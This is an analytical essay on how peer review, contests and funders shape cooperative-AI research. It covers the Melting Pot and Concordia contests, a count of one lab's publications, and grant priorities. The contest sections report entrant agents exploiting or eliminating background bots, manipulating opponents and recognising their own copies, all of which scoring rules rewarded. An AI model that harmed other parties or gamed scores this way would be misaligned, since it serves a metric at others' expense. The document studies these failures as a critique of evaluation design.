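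The report did receive less formal scrutiny. Its 44 authors include Conitzer, Leibo and Wellman, and 13 senior researchers advised on particular sections. The project began in 2023 with discussions between the foundation and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and some case studies came from a hackathon that year. Early versions were presented to several audiences, including one at *Multi-Agent Security* (2023), the NeurIPS workshop organised by Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues. These people were probably better qualified than three randomly assigned reviewers would have been. But the project's organisers chose whom to consult, and nobody outside the project could stop publication or insist on another experiment.

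A long list of authors can also make a report look more authoritative than it is. Hammond and colleagues state that authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim. That rule is sensible for so large a group, but it means readers can't assume that all 44 experts endorse the driving experiment. The report also contains minor errors, such as a placeholder where a reference on composite agents should be, though conference papers have those too.

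Speed, often the main argument for publishing outside review, is a weak one here because the project took from 2023 to early 2025, long enough for NeurIPS to complete its review process more than once. The format did allow the project to cover more ground and to address regulators and philosophers as well as machine learning researchers. A short workshop paper would have been better for getting a single idea out quickly.

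The lack of review matters more when an agenda influences funding. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, credits three recent papers with inspiring its funding call on the safety of interacting agents. A mistaken priority in an agenda could therefore lead to several years of misdirected work, all of which might pass conference review as technically sound. Agendas can get an independent check without having to fit a conference. The publisher could commission signed reviews from critics, including people who think the risks are overstated, and post them with the report. This would add a few months to a project like this one, but readers would learn which recommendations specialists dispute.

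## Contests that score cooperation

Anyone writing a mixed-motive paper has to choose a game, a set of partners and a measure of success, and reviewers can object to all three. In a contest, the organisers make these choices before anyone enters. They only have to persuade one committee, and dozens of teams then produce results that readers can compare, which is useful in a field without an agreed benchmark.

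The NeurIPS competition track reached its tenth edition in 2026. NeurIPS tells reviewers to evaluate proposals "as infrastructure for advancing the field, not as research papers", but organisers must still define the task, the score and the hidden parts of the test, provide baselines, and explain how they will prevent gaming. Organisers can also publish their results as papers. NeurIPS asked the organisers of its 2024 contests to submit their analysis to the next year's datasets and benchmarks track, and for 2026 it also offers a separate volume of contest papers, with guaranteed acceptance after a light review.

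The Cooperative AI Foundation ran two contests at NeurIPS with researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. *Melting Pot Contest 2023* lists "build consensus on metrics for cooperation" among its aims, and *Concordia Contest 2024* uses almost the same wording. Each contest offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing credits. The top entrants could also co-author the report, and a doctoral student may have valued a NeurIPS paper more than the prize money.

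### Melting Pot, 2023

Melting Pot is a collection of small two-dimensional worlds, called substrates, for testing how well agents interact with unfamiliar agents. DeepMind researchers introduced it at ICML in 2021 and later expanded it to more than 50 substrates and over 250 test scenarios. Each substrate sets the map and rules, and each scenario adds a "background population" of bots that the designers have trained. Researchers train their own "focal population" in the substrate and then test it with these bots, which it did not encounter in training.

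Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe how they chose four substrates that call for different kinds of cooperation:

| Substrate | Players | The conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean the river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Players gather resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting, then meet |
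| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | The most common colour of berry ripens fastest, but players prefer different colours |
| Territory | 9 | Players claim walls for income and can permanently remove their neighbours |

Some bots follow simple social rules. One in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning. In the dilemma, some bots cooperate until a partner has defected once or twice, then defect in every later meeting.

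The entrant's agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. An agent that never cleans can do well as a lone visitor among altruists, but a group of such agents gets no apples. Entrants didn't know how many of their agents would be in a given test, so they needed a strategy that worked in both cases.

In a scenario with m focal agents, the contest measured their average reward,

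per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m.

To rank entries, the organisers rescaled the return so that the worst baseline method scored 0 and the best scored 1, according to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest. They left out the bots' rewards and averaged the scores over the scenarios in each substrate, then over the four substrates.

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for testing on 22 public scenarios. The final used 51 hidden scenarios, and most entries were run 80 times on each. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best baseline.

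The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, without training any agents. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and line up, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the rest pick apples. In Territory, they begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the same sequence as a stranger, and try to take its walls and remove it from the game. The sequence serves much the same purpose as the text comparison in CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with copies of itself.

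Other leading teams used learning. One added up its agents' rewards and applied VDN, the value decomposition method designed for common-payoff tasks. Another changed the rewards in Clean Up so that whenever anyone ate an apple, the agents that had recently cleaned got a share of the credit. A third team thought the ideal strategy in the dilemma was to cooperate with its own population and defect against everyone else. It ran out of time to teach its agents to tell the two groups apart, so they learned to cooperate with everyone.

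Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background bots with poor returns, especially when the team had written its rules by hand. In one Territory game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the land peacefully. The top two teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in others.

The organisers drew three lessons. First, they had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't allowed for hand-written rules that could. Second, they should have ranked teams on each substrate, so that nobody could win by excelling at only a few. Third, they should have used several measures of social welfare. They still considered the contest a success, partly because several teams had beaten established baselines. Beating the baselines is good evidence of progress on the score, but weak evidence of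 progress on cooperation because of the harm to the bots.

### Concordia, 2024

The next contest was for language-model agents and used Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind for building text-based worlds. Each agent describes what it wants to say or do, and another language model decides what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of scenario. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends with different tastes choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show talk before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

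Two rules made the winning approach from 2023 hard to repeat. Each team had to submit one agent for all the scenarios, whereas Melting Pot had allowed a different population for each substrate. Every agent also ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so a rich team couldn't win by paying for a better one. Teams wrote only the code that managed the agent's memory, calculations and prompts. The hidden scenarios kept the five basic situations but changed the time, place, number of players and co-players.

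Smith and colleagues' general protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players in its group who act cooperatively, but the contest itself gave each agent its own return, using a scoring system specific to each scenario. The analysis rescaled these returns so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible result and 1 the highest. The ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess based on wins and losses between pairs.

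The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The organisers announced the winners at NeurIPS in December 2024 and published their full analysis a year later. The average score was 0.426, though in one scenario it was close to 0.9. Agents did worse in scenarios that the designers had labelled in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, but their effects are hard to separate because there were eight such labels and only 14 hidden scenarios. The labelled scenarios may also have been harder for a small model for reasons unrelated to cooperation, since agents often lost track of their goals.

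The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 submissions beat the highest baseline, but Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Both can be true if most of the leads were small enough to be due to chance.

After the first round, the top five entries and the rational agent played each other:

| Agent | First-round Elo | Final-round Elo |
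|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Taehun Cha's agent | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a player who leads by d points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). MegaMind's first-round lead of 24 points over Cha's agent therefore implied a win rate of only about 53%. In the final, Cha's agent finished 128 points ahead of MegaMind, which corresponds to 68%. MegaMind came last by Elo, below the baseline, while three voting methods placed it fourth and the baseline last. Elo and all three voting methods ranked Cha's agent first. Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, had designed the agent to look for common ground among the others while still accounting for its own expected profit.

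### When one side gains and the group loses

A hypothetical example shows how the two contests treat selfish behaviour. Three copies of an entrant's agent share some land with one stranger. They can divide it fairly or drive the stranger out, which wastes some of the land's value. Suppose Melting Pot's worst and best baselines earn 4 and 10 per agent, the possible range in Concordia is 0 to 16, and Concordia's designers class driving out a stranger as uncooperative.

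| | Share the land | Drive out the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the entrant's agents gets | 10 | 12 |
| The stranger gets | 10 | 0 |
| Group total | 40 | 36 |
| Melting Pot score | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Concordia score, by proportion of cooperative players | 100% | 25% |
| Concordia score, by rescaled return | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The group loses four points, but the Melting Pot score rises by 0.33. If the same thing happened in every scenario in one substrate, the entrant's final score would rise by 0.33/4, or about 0.08. Concordia's general protocol would penalise the agents heavily, but the returns used in the contest would reward them. Elo would also reward them, because 12 beats 10 in a direct comparison.

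The Concordia organisers could reply that such a scenario shouldn't be in the contest. They aimed for situations in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. Melting Pot required only that an agent could reach its goals while promoting social welfare, not that it had to promote welfare to reach them. Concordia therefore relied on the design of its scenarios to protect against selfishness, and one oversight by a designer could remove that protection. Smith and colleagues also say that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

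Scoring by the group total would fix this example but not every similar one. If driving out the stranger earned the three agents 14 each, the total would rise to 42 while the stranger still got nothing. A score based on the lowest payoff, or on the product of all four payoffs, would fall to zero in both versions. Organisers have to choose between these measures. For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the total, though they mention both alternatives.

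### Were the strangers really strange?

Both contests aimed to test how well agents cooperate with partners they haven't met. In Melting Pot, the same designers built the public and hidden bots by the same process. For ten days before the final, teams could also submit agents twice a day and see their scores, though not the bots' code, on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios used in the final. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios were more like the public ones than they had intended.

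Several participants in Concordia reported much lower scores on the hidden test than in the development phase. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting to the earlier scenarios. If so, the hidden scenarios succeeded in identifying agents that had only learned the public ones.

The final round came closest to testing cooperation between strangers, because rival teams had built the agents. The rankings also changed most in that round. MegaMind chose whichever of several "expert" personalities seemed best against its opponents, and it may have been better at countering the organisers' characters than at countering other entrants' agents. One final with six agents is too little evidence to be sure, but the result is a good reason to include partners that the organisers didn't design.

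### Rules written by hand

A hand-written strategy can cooperate well. Tit-for-tat, which does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, needs only one rule, which is to copy the other player's last move. Anyone can also read the winning code and see exactly how it identifies strangers, which would be much harder with a neural network. Trivedi and colleagues think learned strategies would have had a better chance if the games had been harder to understand. The main drawback of hand-written rules is that a set written for four known games may be useless in a fifth.

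Concordia's entrants also designed strategies by hand, but wrote many of them as prompts. The third-placed agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. Two teams tried to detect copies of their own agent, much like the handshake in Territory. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round, so this approach did not guarantee success when an agent had to work in every scenario.

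A survey of 20 Concordia teams suggests that programming skill mattered more than knowledge of game theory. Teams that rated themselves highly on open-source coding tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.95 with rank, where 1 is best), while those that claimed more knowledge of game theory tended to finish slightly lower (+0.20). These are self-assessments from a small group, but the ranking may reflect programming skill as well as ideas about cooperation.

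### Joint welfare on a leaderboard

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best Melting Pot entries were also the most cooperative. Their team included two of the contest's organisers, Joel Leibo and Rakshit Trivedi. Using labels for the social abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, they estimated how likely each entry was to have each ability. They also estimated a "base chance", which replaces that probability when a scenario doesn't require the ability. The model's expected score is the product of seven of these numbers, one for each ability.

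Suppose that entry A has a base chance of 0.95 but only 0.5 for reciprocity, while entry B has 0.85 and 0.9. In a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities, A's expected score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, and B's is 0.85⁷, or 0.32. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, A's expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37, which is still higher than B's 0.85⁶ × 0.9, or 0.34, even though A is worse at reciprocity.

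Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. High-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. They concluded that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation didn't matter. However, they dropped nine of the 16 labels because these were duplicates or weren't associated with lower scores, and the model predicted several entries poorly. A high base chance could also reflect general competence, which is a legitimate way to win a game but shouldn't decide a contest in cooperation.

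Rankings add a further problem because only one of two agents can place above the other, even when both gain from a deal. One Concordia entrant described an agent that manipulated its opponents in a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed the contest around mutual gain. Participants also complained that the Elo ratings sometimes didn't match their intuitions about cooperation.

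The order of the agents also depended on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues ranked the first-round results in five ways, and Cha's agent came anywhere from second to 13th. MegaMind's rank varied least. It was first or second in all five rankings but then did badly in the final.

Leaderboards are still useful because they attract entrants, and organisers can study welfare afterwards, as both groups did. A future contest could keep the ranking but admit only entries that leave the background players at least as well off as a baseline does. In the land example, this rule would disqualify the agents that drove out the stranger, even in the version where the group total rises.

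A contest can also help a field without measuring cooperation well. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its main goal for Concordia was to build a research community, and the report credits about 70 participants with notable contributions. One was Emanuel Tewolde, later the first author of CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues credit the contest with shifting attention to language models in social dilemmas. Tewolde might have taken up the subject anyway, and nobody has tracked how many of the other entrants stayed in the field.

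### Use after the contests

Researchers were still using Melting Pot in 2026, though not always to study cooperation with strangers. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a new learning method's normalised return on three representative tasks, including Clean Up. The best version scored 100% on all three, while the standard method MAPPO averaged 89.8%. SMAC made this kind of comparison familiar, with one number for each task. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three substrates to develop video-game characters with distinct personalities. Its measures include whether an observer can match a character's behaviour to the right personality, which has little to do with joint gains.

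Other projects stayed closer to the original purpose. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes using Melting Pot to test whether agents can adapt to partners with unfamiliar conventions, but reports no results. A seminar notice posted by NataliaFA for the Cooperative AI Foundation describes Molten Pot, a benchmark that uses five of Melting Pot's substrates. Its agents learn entirely from about a terabyte of recorded games. Researchers tested agents at three levels of social complexity and, according to the notice, found a significant "social robustness gap".

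The 2024 Concordia contest used version 1.8.9 of the library, and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced version 2.0 in August 2025. Anyone comparing a new agent with the 2024 entries needs the old version and the same Gemma model. That model was small even in 2024, so the contest's average score is a poor guide to how well current models cooperate.

*Same Method, Different Task* argues that researchers should use mixed-motive settings to train agents as well as to test them. In its pilot study, 540 language-model agents drew on a shared stock of materials in a game adapted from GovSim. Some agents had to take enough to cover their own costs or be removed. Because of a design flaw, no agent's choices could affect another's, so taking more harmed nobody. Still, 13 of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with costs to cover went bankrupt because they took too little. They may have responded to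 the game's resemblance to familiar stories about shared resources instead of its actual payoffs, but the flaw prevents a proper test of this explanation. If it is right, a contest written in ordinary language could give high marks to agents that recognise a story about cooperation and act as the story leads them to.

ACL's *GLEE Competition*, a newer contest, adds human players. It announced a month of online games in August 2026, attached to a NeurIPS workshop, in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade live against people and other teams' agents.

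## Venue norms compared with other causes

No one seems to have done a bibliometric study of cooperative AI, which would count and compare the field's publications. The closest is probably *A bibliometric study of research topics, collaboration and centrality* (2019), which covers 2,422 articles on the prisoner's dilemma. Nearly all of them came from four publishers and a preprint server, so the collection would miss many papers from NeurIPS and AAMAS.

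Counting cooperation papers year by year wouldn't be enough, because the research around them has grown too. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that all five subfields they compared had gained influence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growing numbers of safety papers since 2016. If a conference published 10 bargaining papers out of 2,000 one year and 20 out of 6,000 some years later, the number would have doubled, but the share would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.33%.

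### Twelve papers from one laboratory

A much smaller count can compare venues while keeping the researchers roughly the same. It covers the 12 papers that Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld both co-wrote and that appeared in journals or conference proceedings from 2022 to 2025. Conitzer leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, and Oesterheld was its assistant director when Filan (2023) interviewed him. The *Vincent Conitzer* page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists 11 of the papers. The twelfth is their TARK paper on choosing a game for others to play.

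| Venue | Subject | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2022 | Teams whose members use the same strategy | Proof and experiment | Common-payoff |
| *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2022 | Safe Pareto improvements | Proof | Mixed-motive |
| AAAI 2023 | Agenda for game-theoretic foundations | Essay | Mixed-motive |
| IJCAI 2023 | Simulating another player | Proof | Mixed-motive |
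| IJCAI 2023 | One player with imperfect memory | Proof | Single agent |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Cooperation between similar agents | Proof and experiment | Mixed-motive |
| TARK 2023 | Rational choice with limited reasoning | Proof | Single agent |
| IJCAI 2024 | Games with imperfect memory | Proof | Games in general |
| AAAI 2025 | Programs that simulate each other | Proof | Mixed-motive |
| AAAI 2025 | Symmetries in games | Proof | Games in general |
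| ICML 2025 | Assistants that interfere with what a person sees | Proof and experiment | Common-payoff |
| TARK 2025 | Choosing a game for others | Proof | Mixed-motive |

The labels are based on each paper's title or abstract, so a paper marked "proof" could also contain a small experiment. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) is a typical example. It proves results about games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another. Predicting an AI agent this way could make it easier to trust.

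Six of the 12 papers are about mixed motives and two are about common payoffs. Both common-payoff papers appeared at ICML. The three papers at ICML and NeurIPS are the only ones that combine proofs with experiments. These patterns are consistent with machine learning conferences favouring experiments and shared rewards.

However, Scott Emmons is the first author of both ICML papers and Stuart Russell is a co-author of both, and neither worked on the other ten. Their interests could explain both the subject and the choice of conference. Three papers is also a very small sample, and the count excludes the laboratory's unsuccessful submissions.

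The rule for choosing papers also matters because it excludes FOCAL work without Oesterheld, such as a 2025 AAMAS paper on simulating players who can randomise unpredictably, and five papers that Conitzer published with other people at ACM EC in the same four years. Conitzer could evidently get papers into EC, but none of the 12 joint papers appeared there. They may have been rejected or never submitted.

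The choice of database can also distort a count. ML Anthology's *Conitzer, Vincent* lists 121 publications but only nine of the 12, because it leaves out TARK and the journal that published the paper on safe Pareto improvements. Anyone relying on it would underestimate how much of the laboratory's theory is about mixed motives.

The Cooperative AI Foundation described 12 grants up to December 2024 and added five in July 2025, with four more still to come. Five of these 17 grants aimed to build a benchmark, run a contest or develop measures. The foundation also supported the reports on the Melting Pot and Concordia contests and the GovSim paper, which all appeared at NeurIPS. All three were experimental and about mixed motives. Adding them brings the total to 15 papers and strengthens the link between NeurIPS and experiments, but not the link between NeurIPS and shared rewards.

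### What funders could have changed

The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Year | Research | Funding and publishing rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DeepMind's apple game | |
| 2019 | SMAC | |
| 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues describe a drift towards common-interest games | First cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS |
| 2021 | Melting Pot | First major grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation |
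| 2023 | | First listed grant for work on language models |
| 2024 | GovSim and the Concordia contest | Foundation announces new grant guidelines in December |
| 2026 | CoopEval | NeurIPS contribution types; AAMAS area for generative and agentic AI |

The Cooperative AI Foundation can't have caused a drift that others had noticed before it made any grants. Its preferences also go against that drift. Its *Research Grants 2025* says that the most important failures happen when agents have different objectives, so the foundation is "significantly less likely" to rate fully cooperative work highly for impact.

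It's unclear whether there was reason to expect less common-payoff research. Dafoe and colleagues predicted in 2020 that much of the field would study pure common interest, and they asked for mixed-motive work to complement it. They also called for tasks in which cooperative skills are "non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", so the demand for measurement came partly from the field's founders, before any reviewer asked for it.

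Funding could still have increased the amount of mixed-motive research after 2021. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, FOCAL received $500,000 from the foundation and was due to get another $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research to develop game theory for advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. But Oesterheld had published on program equilibrium in 2018, and the paper on safe Pareto improvements appeared at AAMAS in 2021, before Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon to lead FOCAL. The grants probably let the two researchers do more of what they already wanted to do.

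A better test would compare applicants who won funding with those who narrowly missed out. If funding changes the questions researchers study, only the funded group should move towards mixed-motive work. If funding just goes to people who were already interested in it, both groups should continue much as before.

The 2025 guidelines came too late to explain GovSim or Concordia. They seem to have put an existing preference in writing, since hardly any of the first 12 grants funded work on a fully cooperative problem. The closest was probably Joseph Halpern's project on how agents form a shared intention, and even that included rewarding or punishing agents for unreliable signals.

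The guidelines may matter more for theory. They give theoretical analyses with "very restrictive assumptions" as an example of work less likely to be relevant to future AI. They also give high priority to understanding and evaluating how well and how willingly AI systems cooperate. Four of the first 12 grants were mainly for definitions, equilibria or methods of combining preferences, but none of the next five was. Two of those five began in 2024, before the guidelines took effect, and the four unpublished grants could change this pattern. Still, if proofs about cooperation become rarer in the late 2020s, the foundation's priorities will be as plausible a cause as reviewers' demands.

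We can't expect many papers from the new guidelines yet. Applications closed in January 2025, projects had up to a year to start, and each could last two years, so some will run until early 2028. Tilli cautioned in 2025 that many projects from the earlier grants had not finished either, and that it was too soon to judge their long-term impact.

Funders can also influence research earlier than conferences do. Under the 2025 process, applicants submitted a two-page outline. The few invited to write a full proposal received detailed feedback from the foundation and could revise the proposal before the final decision. A reviewer could therefore ask for a different game or measure before any work started, whereas NeurIPS reviewers see only the nearly finished paper.

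The Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria also differ from those of academic reviewers. The foundation asks whether someone else would do the work anyway, and notes that several groups competing to solve the same problem may be normal in academia but a poor use of its money. This should discourage small improvements on familiar benchmarks. But the foundation has also paid for new benchmarks and contests, so it has often influenced the field's evidence in the same direction as NeurIPS has.

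### Companies and their computers

DeepMind, the company most closely associated with the field's early agenda, produced some of the best-known research on mixed motives, from the apple game to Melting Pot and Concordia. If companies' interests had turned research away from the subject, their own laboratories should have produced little of it. DeepMind may be an exception, since its researchers may have had unusual freedom and other companies may have cared only about teams with one owner.

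Computing costs are a more plausible barrier. A £10,000 grant to Akbir Khan supported tests of "opponent shaping", the idea behind LOLA, in more complex games. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that related but independent work rebuilt some Melting Pot scenarios in a cheaper form so that more researchers could use them.

The need for computing power can't explain the preference for shared rewards, though. SMAC also took a lot of computing power to run, yet it became the dominant benchmark for cooperative learning. A shortage of computing power should push researchers towards small games and pure theory. FOCAL's papers fit that prediction, but its researchers were theorists long before the laboratory existed. A study could test the explanation by checking whether researchers at universities that gained access to much more computing power then took up mixed-motive problems.

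Commercial demand may have had more influence than computing power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) observes that most groups of agents today work for a single owner. A company has more reason to improve its own group than to pay for research that helps its agents bargain fairly with a competitor's. According to the call, market forces should solve some of the problems between owners, and the funding is for those they don't. If commercial demand is an important cause, mixed-motive research should increase as agents from different companies deal with each other more, whether or not conferences change their rules.

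Companies and funders aren't fully separate causes. Google DeepMind is a partner in the 2026 call, which offers up to $10 million. Two of the foundation's six trustees work at Google DeepMind, and another is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The call's first research area is "sandboxes and testbeds", so it may produce more benchmarks even without demand from conferences.

Company laboratories may simply have given the subject little attention. In its strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) complained of limited interest from universities, companies and governments, and estimated that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity went to interactions between AI systems. It gave no figures, and as a charity that promotes the subject, it has an interest in describing it as neglected.

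### When language models arrived

The arrival of capable language models explains the timing of the recent change better than anything else does. Among the foundation's listed grants, the first to mention language models was for a project on cooperation and negotiation that began in 2023. GovSim and Concordia followed in 2024. NeurIPS introduced its contribution types and AAMAS opened its area for generative agents only in 2026, so neither reform can have started this work.

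Language models also made mixed-motive games easier to set up, but they can't explain the drift that Dafoe and colleagues saw in 2020, when most of this research used agents trained from scratch.

They also don't explain why so much of the new work took the form of benchmarks. Researchers replaced small trained networks with language models, but many kept writing the same kind of paper, with a new test, a list of models and a table of scores. That continuity suggests that publishing expectations mattered, but researchers also need tests because nobody can reliably predict from a language model's design how it will behave in a social dilemma. They might have built just as many benchmarks even if conferences had never rewarded them.

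Emanuel Tewolde's work shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Tewolde co-wrote three of the 12 FOCAL papers, all theoretical and all at AAAI or IJCAI, before leading CoopEval, which combined a proof with a large comparison of language models and appeared at ICML. During this period, Tewolde also took part in the Cooperative AI Foundation's Concordia contest. Better models, the contest and ICML's expectations could each have contributed to the move toward experiments. Tewolde may also have become curious about whether the theory worked in practice. In September 2026, the foundation published a post by Tewolde that proposed a wider research agenda on when and why mechanisms for cooperation work.

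Access to language models was not enough to change what every theorist studied. None of the 12 FOCAL titles mentions language models, even though ten of the papers came out in 2023 or later, after chatbots had become widely known.

### Jobs and prestigious venues

Conitzer's 2022 CV lists acceptance rates beside recent conference papers, including 15% for AAAI, 22% for ICML, 25% for AAMAS, 26% for NeurIPS and 27% for EC. Researchers probably include these numbers because they think selectivity impresses readers.

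By this measure, AAAI was the most selective of the five. In the FOCAL count, AAAI and IJCAI published six papers without experiments, so a theorist can earn prestige without running any. Duke University, for example, promoted Conitzer straight from assistant to full professor in 2011, on a record that included a great deal of theory about voting, auctions and games. But Conitzer's career was exceptional, so it is weak evidence about the prospects of an average doctoral student.

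The effect of hiring on research also depends on venue norms. If a university wants NeurIPS papers and NeurIPS reviewers want benchmarks, a job applicant has reason to build one both to get published and to get hired. If this explanation is right, job seekers should follow reviewers' tastes more closely than tenured professors who study the same problem, and the difference should shrink once the job seekers have secure posts. Career records could test both predictions.

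Short grants may add to the pressure. The foundation's early-career track offers up to £100,000 for at most 12 months, and its assessors consider how much the grant would advance the applicant's career. Someone with a year to produce a result might sensibly work on a known benchmark rather than attempt a difficult theorem.

### What authors have said

An author's statement that reviewers made them change, move or drop a paper would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The cases already described come close but don't provide it. Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote that they left full proofs out of their AAMAS paper for lack of space, which is direct testimony that a page limit affected a paper on cooperation. Steinhardt admitted adding an irrelevant theoretical discussion to a machine learning paper, but the paper wasn't about cooperation. The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper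 track acknowledged turning down excellent technical papers, but they were describing their own decisions, not authors' reactions.

Publication records show changes but not the reasons for them. In 2024, Tewolde and Conitzer published a three-page paper on transforming games at AAMAS and a ten-page paper with the same title at IJCAI. The short version was probably an extended abstract, which would mean that AAMAS had not accepted it as a full paper. But the record doesn't show whether reviewers disliked the proofs, wanted experiments or preferred other papers.

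The similarity paper also changed. It was called "Similarity-based Cooperation" as a preprint in November 2022 and "Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium" at NeurIPS a year later. A reviewer may have asked for a more precise title, or the authors may have thought of it themselves. In his CV, Conitzer describes a journal article on auctions as "very much rewritten" from the conference version, but he doesn't say who wanted the changes.

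The dblp database lists no conference or journal version of two 2024 preprints by Oesterheld, Conitzer and a colleague, one on agents that simulate each other and one on decision theory. Conferences may have rejected them, but the authors could also be preparing journal articles or be content with preprints.

Public reviews could provide firmer evidence. ICLR's records include rejected papers, so a researcher could collect the reviews of mixed-motive submissions and look for requests for experiments, standard benchmarks or a single score. The researcher could then compare each submission with any later version and ask the authors why they made the changes. The researcher would need to check their answers against the reviews, since authors may blame a reviewer's taste for the rejection of a weak paper.

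Even this would miss projects that researchers abandoned before submitting anything. A student who gives up on a bargaining theorem because it seems unpublishable leaves no manuscript, review or preprint. Funders may hold some of the missing records. The Cooperative AI Foundation has received two-page outlines from both funded and rejected applicants, and could ask them what became of each idea. The outlines would be an imperfect sample because applicants write them to suit the foundation's priorities, but they would date from before any conference reviewer had seen the work.
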